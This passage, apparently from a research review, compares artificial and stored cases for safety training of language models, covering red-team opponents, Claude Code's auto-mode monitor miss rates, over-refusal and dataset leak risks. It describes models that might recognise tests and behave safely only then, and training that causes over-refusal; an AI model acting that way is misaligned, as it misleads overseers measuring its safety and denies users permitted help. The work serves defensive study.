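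A capable model might also recognise artificial cases as tests and behave safely only when it sees one. More training on such cases could then improve its test results without making it safer in use. The studies of CHASE and the constitutional classifiers used new attacks, which shows that the learned behaviour extends to other staged attacks. But if those attacks also looked like tests, a model could pass because it recognised them as tests. One precaution is to train a separate classifier to tell artificial cases from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the model probably could too.

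Only real cases can show whether the behaviour transfers to normal use. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of generated ones, although the two sets covered different dangers.

### Artificial cases or stored ones?

Artificial cases are better than stored ones for dangers that the learner has never handled well, because an opponent can keep looking for requests that still cause mistakes. Stored refusals help a model keep what it already knows.

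Replaying stored examples takes fewer resources than creating artificial ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado prevented the rise in harmful compliance with 500 stored examples per task, while CHASE needed a second trained model and further models to judge the answers. Fewer than one in five attempts to create a dangerous driving scene passed every check. Artificial lessons may also be less effective than real ones, and in the upkeep model a lesson that is half as effective has to be given twice as often.

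Both methods can cause over-refusal, but replay can limit it by using output matching. However, output matching can't teach the right response to a new danger. That requires someone to supply a safe answer or a reward, and this step led to over-refusal with both CHASE and the reference answers.

Either kind of collection can be dangerous if it leaks. A set of refused requests contains mostly questions, but a trained opponent can produce new attacks on demand. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore released only the defender and the test code, keeping the opponent and its training data private. Realistic examples for a bioweapon monitor could be even more sensitive because they may include harmful answers as well as questions.

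Developers with very few real cases may do better to keep them for testing and train on artificial ones. If Anthropic had trained the auto mode monitor on its 52 real dangerous actions, it would have had no real cases left to measure how many the monitor missed.
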